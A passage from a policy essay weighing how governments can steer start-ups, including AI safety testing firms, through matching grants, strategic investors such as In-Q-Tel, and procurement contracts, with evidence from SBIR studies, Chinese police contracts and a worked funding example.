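The rules also let firms count money they already have toward the match. Under AFWERX's *Tactical Funding Increase (TACFI) Program Matching Funds Guidance* (2026), private money can count if the firm received it in the 24 months before applying, provided its Phase 2 work had begun by then. All of it must be in the firm's bank account before the Air Force makes the award. A firm that raised $2 million a year before applying can therefore use it to claim $2 million of public money, but the award can't have caused that investment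 unless the investors expected the award when they invested.

AFWERX has a different purpose, which is to get "outside validation" of the technology's commercial potential. It therefore rejects money from the firm's owners and their relatives, ordinary loans, contributions in kind, and deals in which two small companies invest in each other. This reverses the direction of certification, because private investors vouch for the firm to the government. A funding round that closed last year can provide that validation, but it doesn't show how much private money the scheme attracts.

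In *The Warfighter's Pipeline*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Berkenstock and Chung (2025) studied the 65 companies that won STRATFI awards between 2019 and 2024. The 38 with venture backing raised an average of $31.22 million in the 18 months before the award and $31.17 million in the 18 months after it. They point out that a typical $60 million award consists of $15 million of SBIR money, $15 million from a military programme office and $30 million of private investment, much of which the company has often already raised. They want Congress to change the rules so that only private money raised after the award counts towards the match.

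Berkenstock and Chung's before-and-after figures are weaker evidence than they look, and could either understate or overstate the award's effect. A funding round usually lasts a company 18 to 24 months, they write. If most winners had just closed a round to qualify, they would probably raise less for a while afterwards, so raising an equal amount might mean that the award helped. But each round is normally about twice as large as the last, so a company that raises only as much as before may be falling behind. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the winners with similar companies that didn't get a STRATFI.

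The proposal would stop the government from matching rounds that closed before the award, but it would not ensure that the award caused the later rounds. A company with investors ready to sign could ask them to wait a few weeks until the award came through, and the same deal would then count as new money. The Air Force would also have to choose firms before it knew whether investors would back them, so it would lose some of the validation it wants.

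AFWERX's *PY26.1 STRATFI Program Matching Funds Guidance* already allows a compromise, in which private money can arrive during the award if investors have signed letters promising it. But investors who would have invested anyway can sign such letters as easily as those who were waiting for the government.

The legal basis for all of these awards lapsed for six months, until the president signed an act on 13 April 2026 renewing SBIR until 30 September 2031 (Congressional Research Service, *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*, 2026). AFWERX has since reopened competitions, according to Clouse. The act creates a "strategic breakthrough" award of up to $30 million, the ceiling that Berkenstock and Chung had suggested for an expanded STRATFI. From the 2027 fiscal year, agencies must also limit how many proposals a company can submit, in an attempt to deal with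 SBIR mills (Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) summarises both changes). The TACFI guidance, which AFWERX issued in the same month as the act, still counts money raised before the award.

### A much larger gap without a cut-off

The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) seems to give a far more favourable picture of the programme as a whole. Its committee compared 5,919 firms that won defence awards between 2012 and 2020 with 34,351 other small federal research contractors. Of the award winners, 18% had raised private funding, compared with 6% of the others. The gap was 9 percentage points after the committee adjusted for age, size, location and other traits. For patenting, the shares were 34% and 7%, and the adjusted gap was about 23 points.

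The committee states that these gaps are not causal, since the Department of Defense may pick firms with better prospects. The Air Force study suggests how much this selection could matter. Most defence awards in those years were of the specified kind. For specified Air Force awards between 2003 and 2016, Howell and colleagues estimated that winning raised the chance of venture investment by 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5, and had no significant effect on patents. An effect of 9 percentage points is far outside the range that estimate supports.

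The committee covered the whole department and counted money from individual investors and crowdfunding, while the cut-off estimates cover only one service and firms near the cut-off. But these differences would have to be enormous to reconcile the two studies' figures. Selection probably explains most of the gap the committee found, much of it through which firms apply. Firms that enter a research competition already differ from the average federal contractor. The cut-off study avoids this problem because it compares winners with firms that also applied but lost.

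### The award that added most gave the least direction

The Air Force results are discouraging for a government that wants a particular kind of work. The specified awards, for which the Air Force set out what firms should develop, attracted no measurable private investment. The open awards attracted a good deal, but firms decided what to propose. A government that invited proposals for any useful AI product might therefore attract plenty of private money but get very little safety testing.

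The earlier cost-and-benefit model suggests a reason. A firm that chooses its own project proposes something close to what it already hopes to sell, which appeals to investors. Officials may instead pick a project with large public benefits but a small market, so the firm works on it only until the contract ends and no investor follows. If so, venture investment is a biased test of a specified award, because it measures commercial appeal, and the government may have specified the work precisely because there was no commercial interest in it.

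That defence doesn't work for the Air Force's specified awards. The Air Force was asking for things it wanted for itself, yet winning an award didn't make a firm more likely to get a military contract outside SBIR. Officials seem to have been poor at predicting what their own organisation would later buy. The defence would be stronger for work that is useful without a further sale. If an agency pays for a test method and publishes it, the public has the method even if the firm gets no further contracts. Howell and colleagues didn't count the contracted work as an outcome because, in their view, an SBIR prototype that leads to no later contract is useless to the military.

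Specified competitions also varied in how narrowly they set the topic, and the broader ones did better on patents than the narrow ones. Howell had earlier found large positive effects from SBIR awards at the Department of Energy, where a single competition may cover all solar hardware and software. The Department of Energy also gives more of its awards to newcomers, so breadth may not be the whole explanation. Still, both findings fit the idea that the harm comes mainly when an agency specifies the solution rather than just the problem. Congress has taken a step towards less specified competitions with a 2022 law that requires every part of the Department of Defense with an SBIR programme to hold at least one open competition a year.

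Another objection is that the open awards did steer firms. A company that adapts its hospital software for field medics has changed what it develops, even though nobody told it to. On this view, the Air Force chose the customer and let the firm choose the product, and as a result 11 more firms in every hundred got a military contract. Patents that drew on a wide range of earlier work also increased, which suggests that some winners tried something new.

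I think this objection is partly right, but the data can't show how far.

The researchers linked awards to later contracts by firm, not by technology, so a winner may have sold the military something quite different from what it proposed, or its existing product unchanged. Aevum, which designs drone-launched rockets, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019. It won a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September, which left enough time to find a customer but hardly enough to redesign a rocket.

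Patent and contract records also don't show what a firm stopped doing. The average open applicant had 18 employees. If such a firm puts six people on a military version of its product, it has either hired six more, which makes the military version additional work, or taken six off other work, possibly a civilian product that would have been worth more. The contract records would look the same in both cases.

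## Do strategic venture arms change what their companies build?

A strategic venture arm often writes the change it wants into an agreement, unlike the Air Force in its open competitions. In-Q-Tel, which the CIA founded in 1999, typically makes two agreements with a start-up, one to buy a small stake and one to pay the company to adapt a product for government use. The evidence on its effects comes mostly from the companies it backed, whose accounts differ on how much In-Q-Tel changed what they built.

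### How In-Q-Tel works

The CIA had trouble buying commercial software before it went out of date, and many small companies avoided government contracts. In-Q-Tel, a private non-profit that invests public money, was meant to solve both problems. Belko (2004), in *Government Venture Capital*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes how it worked at the time:

1. A group of 13 senior CIA staff asked departments what technology they needed. They removed whatever was too secret to share and sorted the rest into broad "problem sets", such as searching text or protecting networks. The approved list became part of the CIA's contract with In-Q-Tel.
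2. In-Q-Tel looked for companies through proposals, other investors and its own research. By 2004 it had reviewed almost 2,000 proposals and was working with just over 20 companies.
3. Its staff checked whether the technology was unusual, whether the company could stay afloat and sell to commercial customers too, and whether anyone in the intelligence agencies wanted the product. If any answer was no, In-Q-Tel did not invest.
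4. In-Q-Tel invested and agreed with the company on what it would deliver.
5. Agency staff tried the product in a pilot, which the CIA funded so that departments didn't have to use their own budgets. If they liked it, the CIA bought it through its normal purchasing system.

In-Q-Tel has since grown. It now works with more than 15 government agencies, reviews nearly 1,000 companies a year and invests in about 80, according to Aerospace America's *Not-for-Profit Serves as Strategic Investor to Bridge Government Capability Gaps* (2026).

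The share purchase is ordinary investment. *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA* (Smith, 2014), a presentation by a former CIA general counsel, says In-Q-Tel takes "modest equity". The work programme, which pays for specified changes, is the part that could steer a company. *In-Q-Tel* (Reinert, 2013) quotes the example of a company with a new antenna that the CIA could use only if it were half the size. In-Q-Tel could pay the company to shrink it. In the earlier model, this kind of tied payment changed the firm's choice. One company told Belko that it couldn't send an invoice until In-Q-Tel had approved each piece of software, which could take up to 45 days.

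Much of In-Q-Tel's work is choosing companies whose products already come close to what the CIA needs, before it pays for any changes. The technology chief of one company estimated that In-Q-Tel expected a product to meet about 85% of the agency's need and paid for the rest. It also refuses to back a product that has no commercial market, however useful the CIA might find it. So In-Q-Tel could pay a company that already sells tests for AI agents to adapt those tests to a classified network, but it would turn down a company whose tests only a government would buy.

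A solvent company with a commercial product is also fairly likely to find private money, which raises the risk of deadweight. But In-Q-Tel accepts markets too small for ordinary venture funds, its chief of staff told German (2025) in the Fortune article *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*. One example is Bounce Imaging, which makes a camera that police or soldiers can throw into a room before they enter. When In-Q-Tel invested in 2018, the company had about 10 employees and $1 million a year in business. By 2025 it had tripled its staff and expected $15 million. The investment may well have made this growth possible, but the company was already making the camera, and about 100 police agencies were trying it out.

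### The 2001 review

Congress ordered an outside review of In-Q-Tel in its second year, and the CIA chose Business Executives for National Security, a non-profit, to conduct it. Thirty members took part, many from venture capital firms and investment banks, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). Nextgov's *CIA's In-Q-Tel still proving its worth* (2001) reports that several were sceptical at first, but the panel decided that the business model "makes sense". It advised against extending In-Q-Tel's work beyond the CIA for the time being.

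This was an expert review of In-Q-Tel's strategy, structure and technology. The panel had little to review. In-Q-Tel had put $30 million into about two dozen projects and brought three products to the pilot stage, according to Route Fifty's *Study says CIA's In-Q-Tel is on right track, but needs fine-tuning* (2001). The panel thought it was too early to judge success and recommended three more years. The review also had no comparison group, so the panel could not know whether the CIA would have found the same three products through its usual suppliers.

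The panel's most useful finding was that the CIA had not clearly defined what technology it needed. A fund can't steer companies towards a need that nobody has stated, and the Air Force's specified awards suggest that even a detailed statement of need may be wrong. Secrecy makes the problem worse. An executive at one In-Q-Tel company complained to Belko that In-Q-Tel sometimes blocked contact between the company and the people who would use its software, so the company had to guess at their problems.

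### Would the companies have reached the CIA anyway?

Belko asked whether In-Q-Tel had created business relationships that would not otherwise have existed. The thesis uses telephone interviews with executives at 13 companies, conducted between November 2003 and January 2004. Belko requested interviews with all 21 companies on In-Q-Tel's public list, but six never replied, one declined and one interview was unusable. The thesis includes no interviews with companies that In-Q-Tel had turned down, or with the three it had backed that had since gone out of business. The CIA chose not to take part.

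Four of the 13 companies had not seriously pursued government business before In-Q-Tel invested. Another four wanted it but had made little progress or had serious worries about government contracts, and five were already pursuing it with some success. Belko concluded that In-Q-Tel had created new relationships, most obviously for the first four.

Even those four are not all clear cases. One had already made a sale to an Army group through a larger contractor. The founder of another had worked in or with government for almost 20 years. A third had met the CIA's chief information officer, and In-Q-Tel invested in it about two months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its executive said "we'll never know" whether the company would have turned to government customers after the attacks anyway, but thought it might have.

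The fourth is much more convincing. The company was far from Washington, employed nobody who had sold to the government, and was within weeks of closing when In-Q-Tel came back to it after a year without contact. Without the money, it would probably not have sold anything to anyone. (It is also hard to see how it passed the test of financial health.)

The attacks complicate the whole study because intelligence agencies suddenly wanted software that could search and connect large amounts of information, which many of these companies sold. Similar companies without In-Q-Tel's backing might also have won government customers in those two years, and the interviews can't separate In-Q-Tel's help from the surge in demand. In-Q-Tel had also supplied the executives' contact details, which may have discouraged complaints.

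The executives were often more enthusiastic about In-Q-Tel's contacts and reputation than about its money. Ten cited introductions and access to customers as valuable, nine the validation of their technology, and nine the funding. One said the company would have accepted as little as $75,000 to have In-Q-Tel's backing. The company later raised about $11 million, and the executive credited In-Q-Tel's vetting for the good price.

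If the executive was right, that is an example of certification. But In-Q-Tel also followed private investors. Another company had tried several times to interest In-Q-Tel, which got in touch only after Kleiner Perkins, a well-known venture firm, had invested. Twelve of the 13 companies had money from other sources, so In-Q-Tel was rarely the only investor willing to take the risk.

### What the companies changed

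The interviews are more informative about steering, although it was not the main subject of the thesis. Belko asked each executive whether In-Q-Tel had affected how the company developed or marketed its products. Seven of the answers show the range:

| Company | Effect on the product, by the executive's account |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change of direction, but some features came in a different order |
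| 6 | Development the company would not otherwise have done, on the same core technology |
| 8 | New features, about 90% of them with no immediate commercial use |
| 10 | Same course, with some work done sooner |
| 11 | New features, some too specialised for the company to have considered otherwise |
| 12 | Changes that were all equally useful to commercial customers |
| 13 | Planned features brought forward |

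Companies 6, 8 and 11 did things they probably would not have done without In-Q-Tel or the agency behind it. The other four mostly did what they had intended to do, sooner or in a different order. Getting a feature two years early may be very valuable to an agency. But building one feature first delays another, and the interviews don't record what the companies postponed.

Company 9 gives the clearest picture of a product before and after In-Q-Tel's involvement. The CIA already used the company's desktop software and wanted a web-server version that a whole organisation could use. The company had other priorities, but the CIA said it badly needed the new version and introduced the company to In-Q-Tel, which could help pay for it. In-Q-Tel's specialists then spent two or three months questioning the company about its technology. The chief executive said the relationship had changed how the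 company developed its products, though not how it marketed them to commercial customers.

In-Q-Tel achieved this through a specific request with funding attached. It had very little influence as a shareholder, and by the time of the interview it was not among the company's ten largest investors. Software companies were moving from desktops to web servers in those years, though, so In-Q-Tel may only have sped up a version that Company 9 would later have built for commercial customers.

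Companies 8, 9 and 11 all had government customers before In-Q-Tel invested. By contrast, the company that In-Q-Tel rescued from closure described the effect on its product as tactical, although In-Q-Tel had helped write detailed specifications for two new versions. So the best evidence of steering and the best evidence of additionality come from different companies. In-Q-Tel changed the products of some existing government suppliers, and it saved at least one company that the government might never have found.

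A more recent case shows how small a documented change can be. Altaeros makes a blimp that carries communications equipment and flies without a ground crew. At a demonstration for In-Q-Tel and a government agency, the blimp tore apart in the air. The agency suggested buying stronger fabric from one of the military's two suppliers, and the next version worked, according to German. The advice may have saved Altaeros a lot of time, but any company would have looked for stronger fabric after a failure like that in front of a customer.

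In-Q-Tel's own measures don't show whether companies changed their products. It reports that government users test the technology of about 70% of its companies and that about 50% is adopted, figures that a vice president called very high for such early technology in the Aerospace America article. High figures are to be expected, because In-Q-Tel looks for a government user before it invests. A product can also succeed on both measures unchanged. In 2003 In-Q-Tel backed Keyhole, whose mapping software later became Google Earth. By In-Q-Tel's account, the software was supporting American troops in Iraq within weeks, which left little time to redesign it.

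### Private money alongside In-Q-Tel's

In-Q-Tel has reported different figures for how much other investors put in for each dollar it invests. Its chief executive told Congress in 2002 that the amount was between $2 and $20, as Belko notes. Smith gave an average of $11 in 2014, and German reports about $40 in 2025.

These ratios can't show how much private money In-Q-Tel attracted, for the reasons given earlier. The rise from $11 to $40 also doesn't show that it became better at attracting money, because venture rounds have grown and a few very successful companies can raise an average sharply. If In-Q-Tel put $1 million into each of 40 companies, and private investors put $5 million into each of 39 of them and $1.4 billion into the last, the overall ratio would be about 40, even though it would be 5 at all but one company. In-Q-Tel's real figures may be similarly skewed, since it was an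 early backer of Palantir and Anduril, which have both become enormous.

Some direct testimony indicates that private investors follow In-Q-Tel. A managing director at General Catalyst, a large venture firm, told German that the "stamp of approval" from In-Q-Tel's technical vetting was worth having. The firm has several times noticed In-Q-Tel's early choices and invested alongside it. This supports the idea of certification but doesn't show that those companies would have struggled to find another investor.

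A high ratio also has a drawback for a government that wants influence. If a company sells 20% of its shares in one round, In-Q-Tel's part of that 20% shrinks as the private money grows:

| Year | Private dollars per In-Q-Tel dollar | In-Q-Tel's stake if the round sold 20% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2 to 20 | 6.7% to 1.0% |
| 2014 | 11 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | about 40 | 0.5% |

The real stakes will differ, since the reported ratios may cover several rounds. But a fund that promotes having supplied only one of every 41 dollars invested can't also expect to sway the company with its votes.

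### What a strategic investor can cost a start-up

In-Q-Tel's founders modelled it on the investment arms of companies such as Intel, Motorola and Disney, according to Smith. Corporate venture capital is therefore the closest comparison that researchers have tested on a large scale. Berger, Calligaris and colleagues found that start-ups' innovation intensity fell relative to a comparison group after a corporation invested.

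This gives little reason to expect a strategic investor to make a start-up more inventive, but the investor could still steer what it builds. A company that spends a year making its desktop software run on a server may do what its investor wanted and invent almost nothing. A start-up might also become less inventive because it has turned from research to sales, whoever its investors are. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what each investor had asked for.

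A corporate investor might copy a start-up's technology and compete with it. This danger is smaller with In-Q-Tel because the CIA doesn't sell software. Still, several executives told Belko that intellectual property was the hardest part of the negotiation. Company 6 had to license its software to the whole CIA, and later realised that it could not sell the agency the same software again. Company 8 found In-Q-Tel's terms more demanding than those of an ordinary government sale and refused some of them.

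In-Q-Tel also combines investing and purchasing, roles that a corporation may keep separate. The head of Company 2, which was about to take money from corporate investors, said those investors' own rules barred them from any part in purchasing. In-Q-Tel had to arrange a work programme before it could invest, but it had no procurement officers. In the executive's view, the company's first contract failed as a result, and people inside the CIA had to start fixing it. Despite the contracting problems, the executive called In-Q-Tel "incredibly valuable" and thought the relationship had made the company much stronger.

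More basically, Reinert argues that the CIA is not equipped for a business as risky as venture capital, and that financing stakes in private companies raises ethical problems for a government body. Reinert also warns that companies with foreign operations could draw the United States into disputes abroad. These are mostly arguments against owning shares, so someone could accept all of them and still want the CIA to pay for product changes such as a smaller antenna.

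A link to an intelligence agency may also affect a company's reputation. Company 5 sold software that promised its users privacy, and its managers worried that the CIA connection would put customers off. They found that it helped, because In-Q-Tel was willing to explain that it had been attracted by the privacy protections. An AI assurance firm might not benefit in the same way. Its customers pay for a judgement that outsiders will trust, and outsiders may wonder what a firm with a secret client has agreed not to publish. The head of Integrated Tactical Technologies, which makes a tiny microphone that fits over a back tooth, credits In-Q-Tel with the product's existence but couldn't tell German who buys it. Such secrecy is tolerable for a microphone maker but would be a serious handicap for a company whose product is a public test report.

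### A small stake without a work programme

Britain's National Security Strategic Investment Fund usually takes a minority stake and does not lead the round, so it depends on another investor's terms, as Future Fund: Breakthrough did at first. Suppose the fund puts £2 million into a £10 million round that sells 20% of a company. It then owns 4%, and the founders can outvote it on anything. It could also ask for regular information, an observer seat on the board, or a separate agreement about a particular product, but the company need not agree if it can easily replace the £2 million. The fund's best offer is probably an introduction to a government buyer, which gives the company a commercial reason to listen.

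A small public investor might also have influence through the threat of not investing again. If a national security fund declined to join a start-up's next round, other investors could suspect that it had found a flaw in the technology or that no agency wanted the product. An AI testing start-up with a single private backer might change its plans to avoid that. But a company that several investors are eager to fund, such as Goodfire, would have little reason to, and the fund would damage its own investment by carrying out the threat.

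## Does a government steer more as a customer than as a shareholder?

In-Q-Tel changed products mainly through the work it paid for, and hardly at all through its shares. A government might therefore do better to be a customer without buying shares. There seems to be no study in which similar start-ups received either a contract or a share investment and their products were then compared, so the evidence comes from research on government contracts alone.

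### Why a purchase can change what a firm builds

In the earlier model, a firm switched from product A to safety product B for a payment of more than 3, but not when it sold shares to the government.

A first contract worth much less than 3 can still be enough for the firm to choose B if it might lead to more orders. Suppose the firm would make a profit of 1 on a trial contract for B, and a successful trial has an even chance of bringing further orders worth 5. The contract then adds 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 to the value of B, so the firm builds B. If the firm thinks the chance is only one in four, the contract adds 2.25 and the firm builds A.

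A government can also compensate the firm partly with data. It may hold records that no private customer has, such as reports of failures in its own AI systems. If the firm can get these records only by taking the contract, whatever it earns by using them in other products also counts towards the 3.

### Police contracts and facial recognition in China

Facial-recognition software learns from many images of faces, and the Chinese police have far more than any private company. A firm that wins a police contract can train its software on street video, then use it in a product for shops. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) measures how much this access to data affected what firms produced.

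The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to government contracts issued between 2013 and 2019. For 919 of the firms, the first contract came from the police or another public security agency. The researchers called a contract data-rich if the agency's area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They compared how each group's software releases changed after the first contract. Both groups had won public security contracts, with the money and reputation that come with them, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the data.

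Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce contracts, an increase of 20% over the pre-contract level. They also released 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 52%.

The two groups of firms had followed similar trends before their contracts, which makes it less likely that those with data-rich contracts would have pulled ahead anyway. Those firms were older and had already produced more software, but adjusting for age, funding and earlier output barely changed the result. The gap also appeared among subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract. Outsiders would learn little about such a firm from one more contract, so certification is a less likely explanation for the gap.

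The published estimates can also give a rough idea of direction. These figures are for a typical firm, leaving out growth common to all the firms and products with no clear customer:

| | Commercial products | Government products | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first contract | 9.2 | 5.6 | 38% |
| Three years after a data-scarce contract | 15.0 | 11.2 | 43% |
| Three years after a data-rich contract | 16.9 | 14.1 | 46% |

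The extra data mostly led to growth, raising output by almost five products but the government share by only about 3 percentage points. The true shift may be larger, because the program that sorted products by customer was right only about 72% of the time, and such errors tend to blur differences between categories. The rise from 38% to 43% might be the effect of winning any police contract, but some firms may have sought police work because they were already moving toward government customers.

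Commercial output rose along with government output because one trained system could serve both kinds of customer. Beraja and colleagues contrast this with research by Clemens and Rogers, who found that firms making artificial limbs in wartime specialised in what the government wanted. An AI testing firm could be more like the Chinese firms. If it learns how attackers trick a tax office's AI agent, it can test a bank's agent against the same tricks, unless the government contract requires it to keep them secret.

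### The buyer's direction and the public's interest

In research summarised in The Living Library's *ai tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that local unrest led Chinese governments to buy more facial recognition, and that the purchases helped to suppress unrest. The police got more of the software they wanted, which is some evidence that a government can steer companies as a customer. The people being filmed had no part in writing the contracts and may not have gained from them.

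In *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, an earlier version of the contract study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI might promote growth but also distort innovation, draw resources away from other uses and infringe civil liberties. The published version adds that giving data to selected firms could discourage new competitors.

### Research contracts that lead to sales

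In April 2021 NASA chose SpaceX alone to continue developing a lunar lander. Blue Origin, which had lost, offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs to stay in the competition. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, use this case to explain why a company would pay to do a government's research. The company that wins the research contract can often expect much larger orders later, without competing for them.

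Belenzon and Cioaca matched American federal contracts from 1980 to 2015 with 4,520 listed companies. On average, contractors received $18 million a year in research contracts and $93 million in later contracts for products and services. An extra $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on research and development. The company also published 3% more scientific papers and employed 10% more renowned scientists, though it didn't patent more.

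A company with a promising new technology might win more contracts and also raise its research budget for reasons unrelated to those contracts. To account for this, the researchers used changes in contracts that had little to do with any one company, such as windfalls in agency budgets and the shift in government spending after the Cold War.

An older study reached a similar figure. As Belenzon and Cioaca report, Lichtenberg (1988) followed 169 American contractors from 1979 to 1984 and estimated that each extra dollar of competitively awarded contracts raised a company's own research spending by 54 cents. At the time, the Department of Defense awarded most federal contract money (86% in 1982). Lichtenberg thought companies were spending in the hope of winning larger contracts without competition. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Lichtenberg counted contracts of every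 kind rather than only those for research.

These results are mainly about additionality, but there is one hint that the contracts also affected the direction of the company's research. They increased the number of papers that the company's own patents didn't cite. The company apparently did research with little immediate use in its commercial products, presumably because a government customer might want it.

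The hope of later orders can be worth far more than the contract itself. In *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues studied how share prices responded to news of research contracts. On average, investors valued a contract at 19 times the most revenue it could bring in directly. Some of that value may reflect certification rather than the hope of later orders.

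Start-ups can't count on the same effect. In the final version of *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2025) found that the increase in research was concentrated in large companies that both develop and produce what they sell. It had also weakened over time as the government separated research contracts from production contracts. The Air Force's specified awards, which didn't make later military contracts more likely, may have had the same weakness. But a small AI testing firm, unlike a small rocket company, can supply its finished product without building a factory, so an agency could credibly promise to buy from it.

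*The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025) provides some direct evidence on small firms, based on $42 billion in federal research contracts with high-tech start-ups. To separate the contracts' effect from the quality of the firms, Cioaca used rises in contract value at the end of the government's financial year and the eligibility rules of small-business programmes. The start-ups gained significantly, but the gains varied widely by industry and firm. Much of the improvement came from using the contracts to try out new markets, particularly at firms that had been growing slowly.

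### The price of changing direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much a government would have to pay to move scientists to a different topic, based on medical researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. In the agency's open competitions, scientists may propose almost any health research. The agency also requests work on particular topics and sets money aside for it, often because too few scientists are working in those areas.

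Myers paired every potential applicant with every request, about 20 million pairs in all, and used software to score how closely each request resembled the scientist's earlier papers. The score rose most when the request and the papers mentioned the same rare topics. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on similarity and on the money available. If a certain loss of similarity deters a scientist as much as an extra $500,000 attracts them, $500,000 is the price of that change in direction. More money also attracts more rivals, so Myers adjusted for the competition scientists could expect.

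Getting a scientist to shift their research by one standard deviation of similarity took a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of the 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year and describes the shift as "qualitatively small". In an example from the online appendix, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and the shift is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing one for the monkey relative of HIV.

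Myers attributes the high price partly to equipment, since a laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000, and partly to specialised knowledge and personal preference. Scientists responded to money, but much less than to familiarity. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a request affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

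So the requests worked largely by finding scientists who were already close to the topic. That can still be a good use of money. In the published paper, Myers concluded that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursued them. In the 2018 draft, Myers had judged the costs and benefits of targeted and open research to be about equal.

Redirecting a start-up should take less money than redirecting a laboratory, so the fourfold figure shouldn't be applied to start-ups. A senior scientist who ignores a request can still apply to the open competition, while a start-up with four months of cash may have no other offer. Software engineers don't need new laboratories to change projects, and they mostly work on what their managers choose. Founders also change products often, especially before they have many customers.

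But a start-up has fewer people to reassign. If it takes three of its eight engineers off the main product, it may miss a release that existing customers are waiting for. Its staff may also know one narrow method well and little else. A company that tests chatbots for offensive replies would have to learn a good deal before it could test whether an AI agent resists attack, and a company that writes advertising software would have to learn nearly everything. A government that wants agents tested this way should first approach a firm that already does it or, failing that, the chatbot tester.

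### Slow purchases, custom features and the wrong buyer

Government purchasing can take longer than a start-up can wait. If a department needs a year to sign a contract and the firm has nine months of cash, the firm will run out of money before the revenue arrives. Delay also reduces additionality, because the firms that can wait are those with money from elsewhere. A department can reduce the problem by ordering a small trial first or paying part of the price in advance, which American research contracts allow. If neither is possible, the firm may need a quick share purchase or loan to survive until the contract arrives.

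A department may also ask for features that no other customer wants. After two years of building them, the firm could have nothing to sell to anyone else. In-Q-Tel limited this risk by choosing products that were already close to what the CIA needed. A department could instead describe the failure it is worried about and let the firm design the test, which would make the result more likely to sell elsewhere. Some custom work is unavoidable, though, and the department should expect to pay more for it.

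How well a government can steer as a customer depends heavily on the officials who do the buying. In *Buyers Role in Innovation Procurement*, Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues used the deaths of managers in American government offices to estimate the buyers' effect on research contracts. They found that buyers had a sizeable positive effect on the number of patents the contracts produced and on how often later patents cited them. Buyers mattered most before the contract was awarded. Officials who don't understand AI testing could easily specify a test that is simple to pass, and then pay for it year after year.

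The most serious objection is that the departments with the most money may not want to buy safety work. In 2015, the Department of Defense awarded 62% of American federal contract money. If a government simply tells its departments to buy more from AI start-ups, it will probably get a lot of defence and surveillance software. Some of that work overlaps with safety, as when an army wants to know whether an enemy could manipulate its AI systems. But an army has little reason to pay for tests of whether a benefits agency treats claimants fairly. The government would have to give the budget for those tests to the benefits agency or to a body with a duty to protect the public.

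Buying shares doesn't avoid this problem, because strategic venture arms also serve security agencies. I think the objection is about which public body controls the money. It is stronger for purchases only because they have more influence on what firms build.

A testing firm that depends on one government customer has a reason to go easy on that customer's systems, much as a firm that depends on an AI developer does. Having several customers would weaken that incentive, as would a right to publish the results.

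### Worked example: £2 million in shares or in orders

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An AI testing firm has 16 staff, who cost £100,000 a year each, and its annual sales of £1.6 million just cover its costs. The founders own all the shares and want to build a tool that measures how satisfied people are with chatbots. The government wants to know whether AI agents that handle benefit claims can be tricked into revealing claimants' records.

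In the first offer, a public fund pays £2 million for 20% of the company. That is enough to hire ten engineers for two years, and the founders put all ten on the satisfaction tool. In the second, a department pays £2 million over two years for the agent tests. The tests need seven engineers, and the rest of the money pays for three more to work on a smaller version of the satisfaction tool.

Suppose each engineer on the satisfaction tool eventually adds £100,000 a year in sales, and banks buy an adapted version of the agent tests for £300,000 a year. The department may renew its contract at £1 million a year. Investors value the company at five times its commercial sales plus twice its government sales. The multiple for government sales is lower because a single department could cancel.

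| After two years | Share purchase | Contract, renewed | Contract, not renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who worked on agent tests | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Engineers who worked on the satisfaction tool | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Annual commercial sales | £2.6m | £2.2m | £2.2m |
| Annual government sales | £0 | £1.0m | £0 |
| Annual cost of all 26 staff | £2.6m | £2.6m | £2.6m |
| Value of the company | £13.0m | £13.0m | £11.0m |
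| Value of the founders' shares | £10.4m | £13.0m | £11.0m |

The share purchase helps the firm grow but leads to no more safety testing than before, whereas the contract gives it a new safety product and a second group of customers. If the department doesn't renew the contract, sales fall £400,000 short of costs and the firm has to let four staff go or find new money. It would then raise its next round at a lower valuation, from investors who will ask why the department left.

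The founders do better with the contract in either case, because they keep all their shares, but this depends on banks also wanting the agent tests. If no one else wants them, the company is worth £11.5 million if the contract is renewed and £9.5 million if it is not. After a share purchase, the founders' shares would be worth £10.4 million, so they should accept the contract only if they think the chance of renewal is above 45%. A department that could credibly promise to renew could redirect the firm without offering a higher price.

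The gap is wider if a private investor would have bought the same shares for £2 million. The public share purchase then changes nothing, whereas the firm could take a government contract as well as the private money. It would then have seven new engineers on agent tests and up to thirteen on the satisfaction tool, if it could hire and manage that many.

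## What are governments now offering AI safety and assurance firms?

Britain now offers start-ups both of the deals in that example through one body, Sovereign AI. This government venture fund, launched in April 2026 with £500 million, buys shares in AI companies, gives them time on public supercomputers and pays some of them to develop products for government departments. It names AI safety as one of its priorities, but so far its money has gone mostly to chips, new kinds of AI model, medicine and defence. Smaller British schemes reserve money for AI assurance or alignment research, and a few schemes abroad are open to the same firms.

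### Shares and supercomputer time

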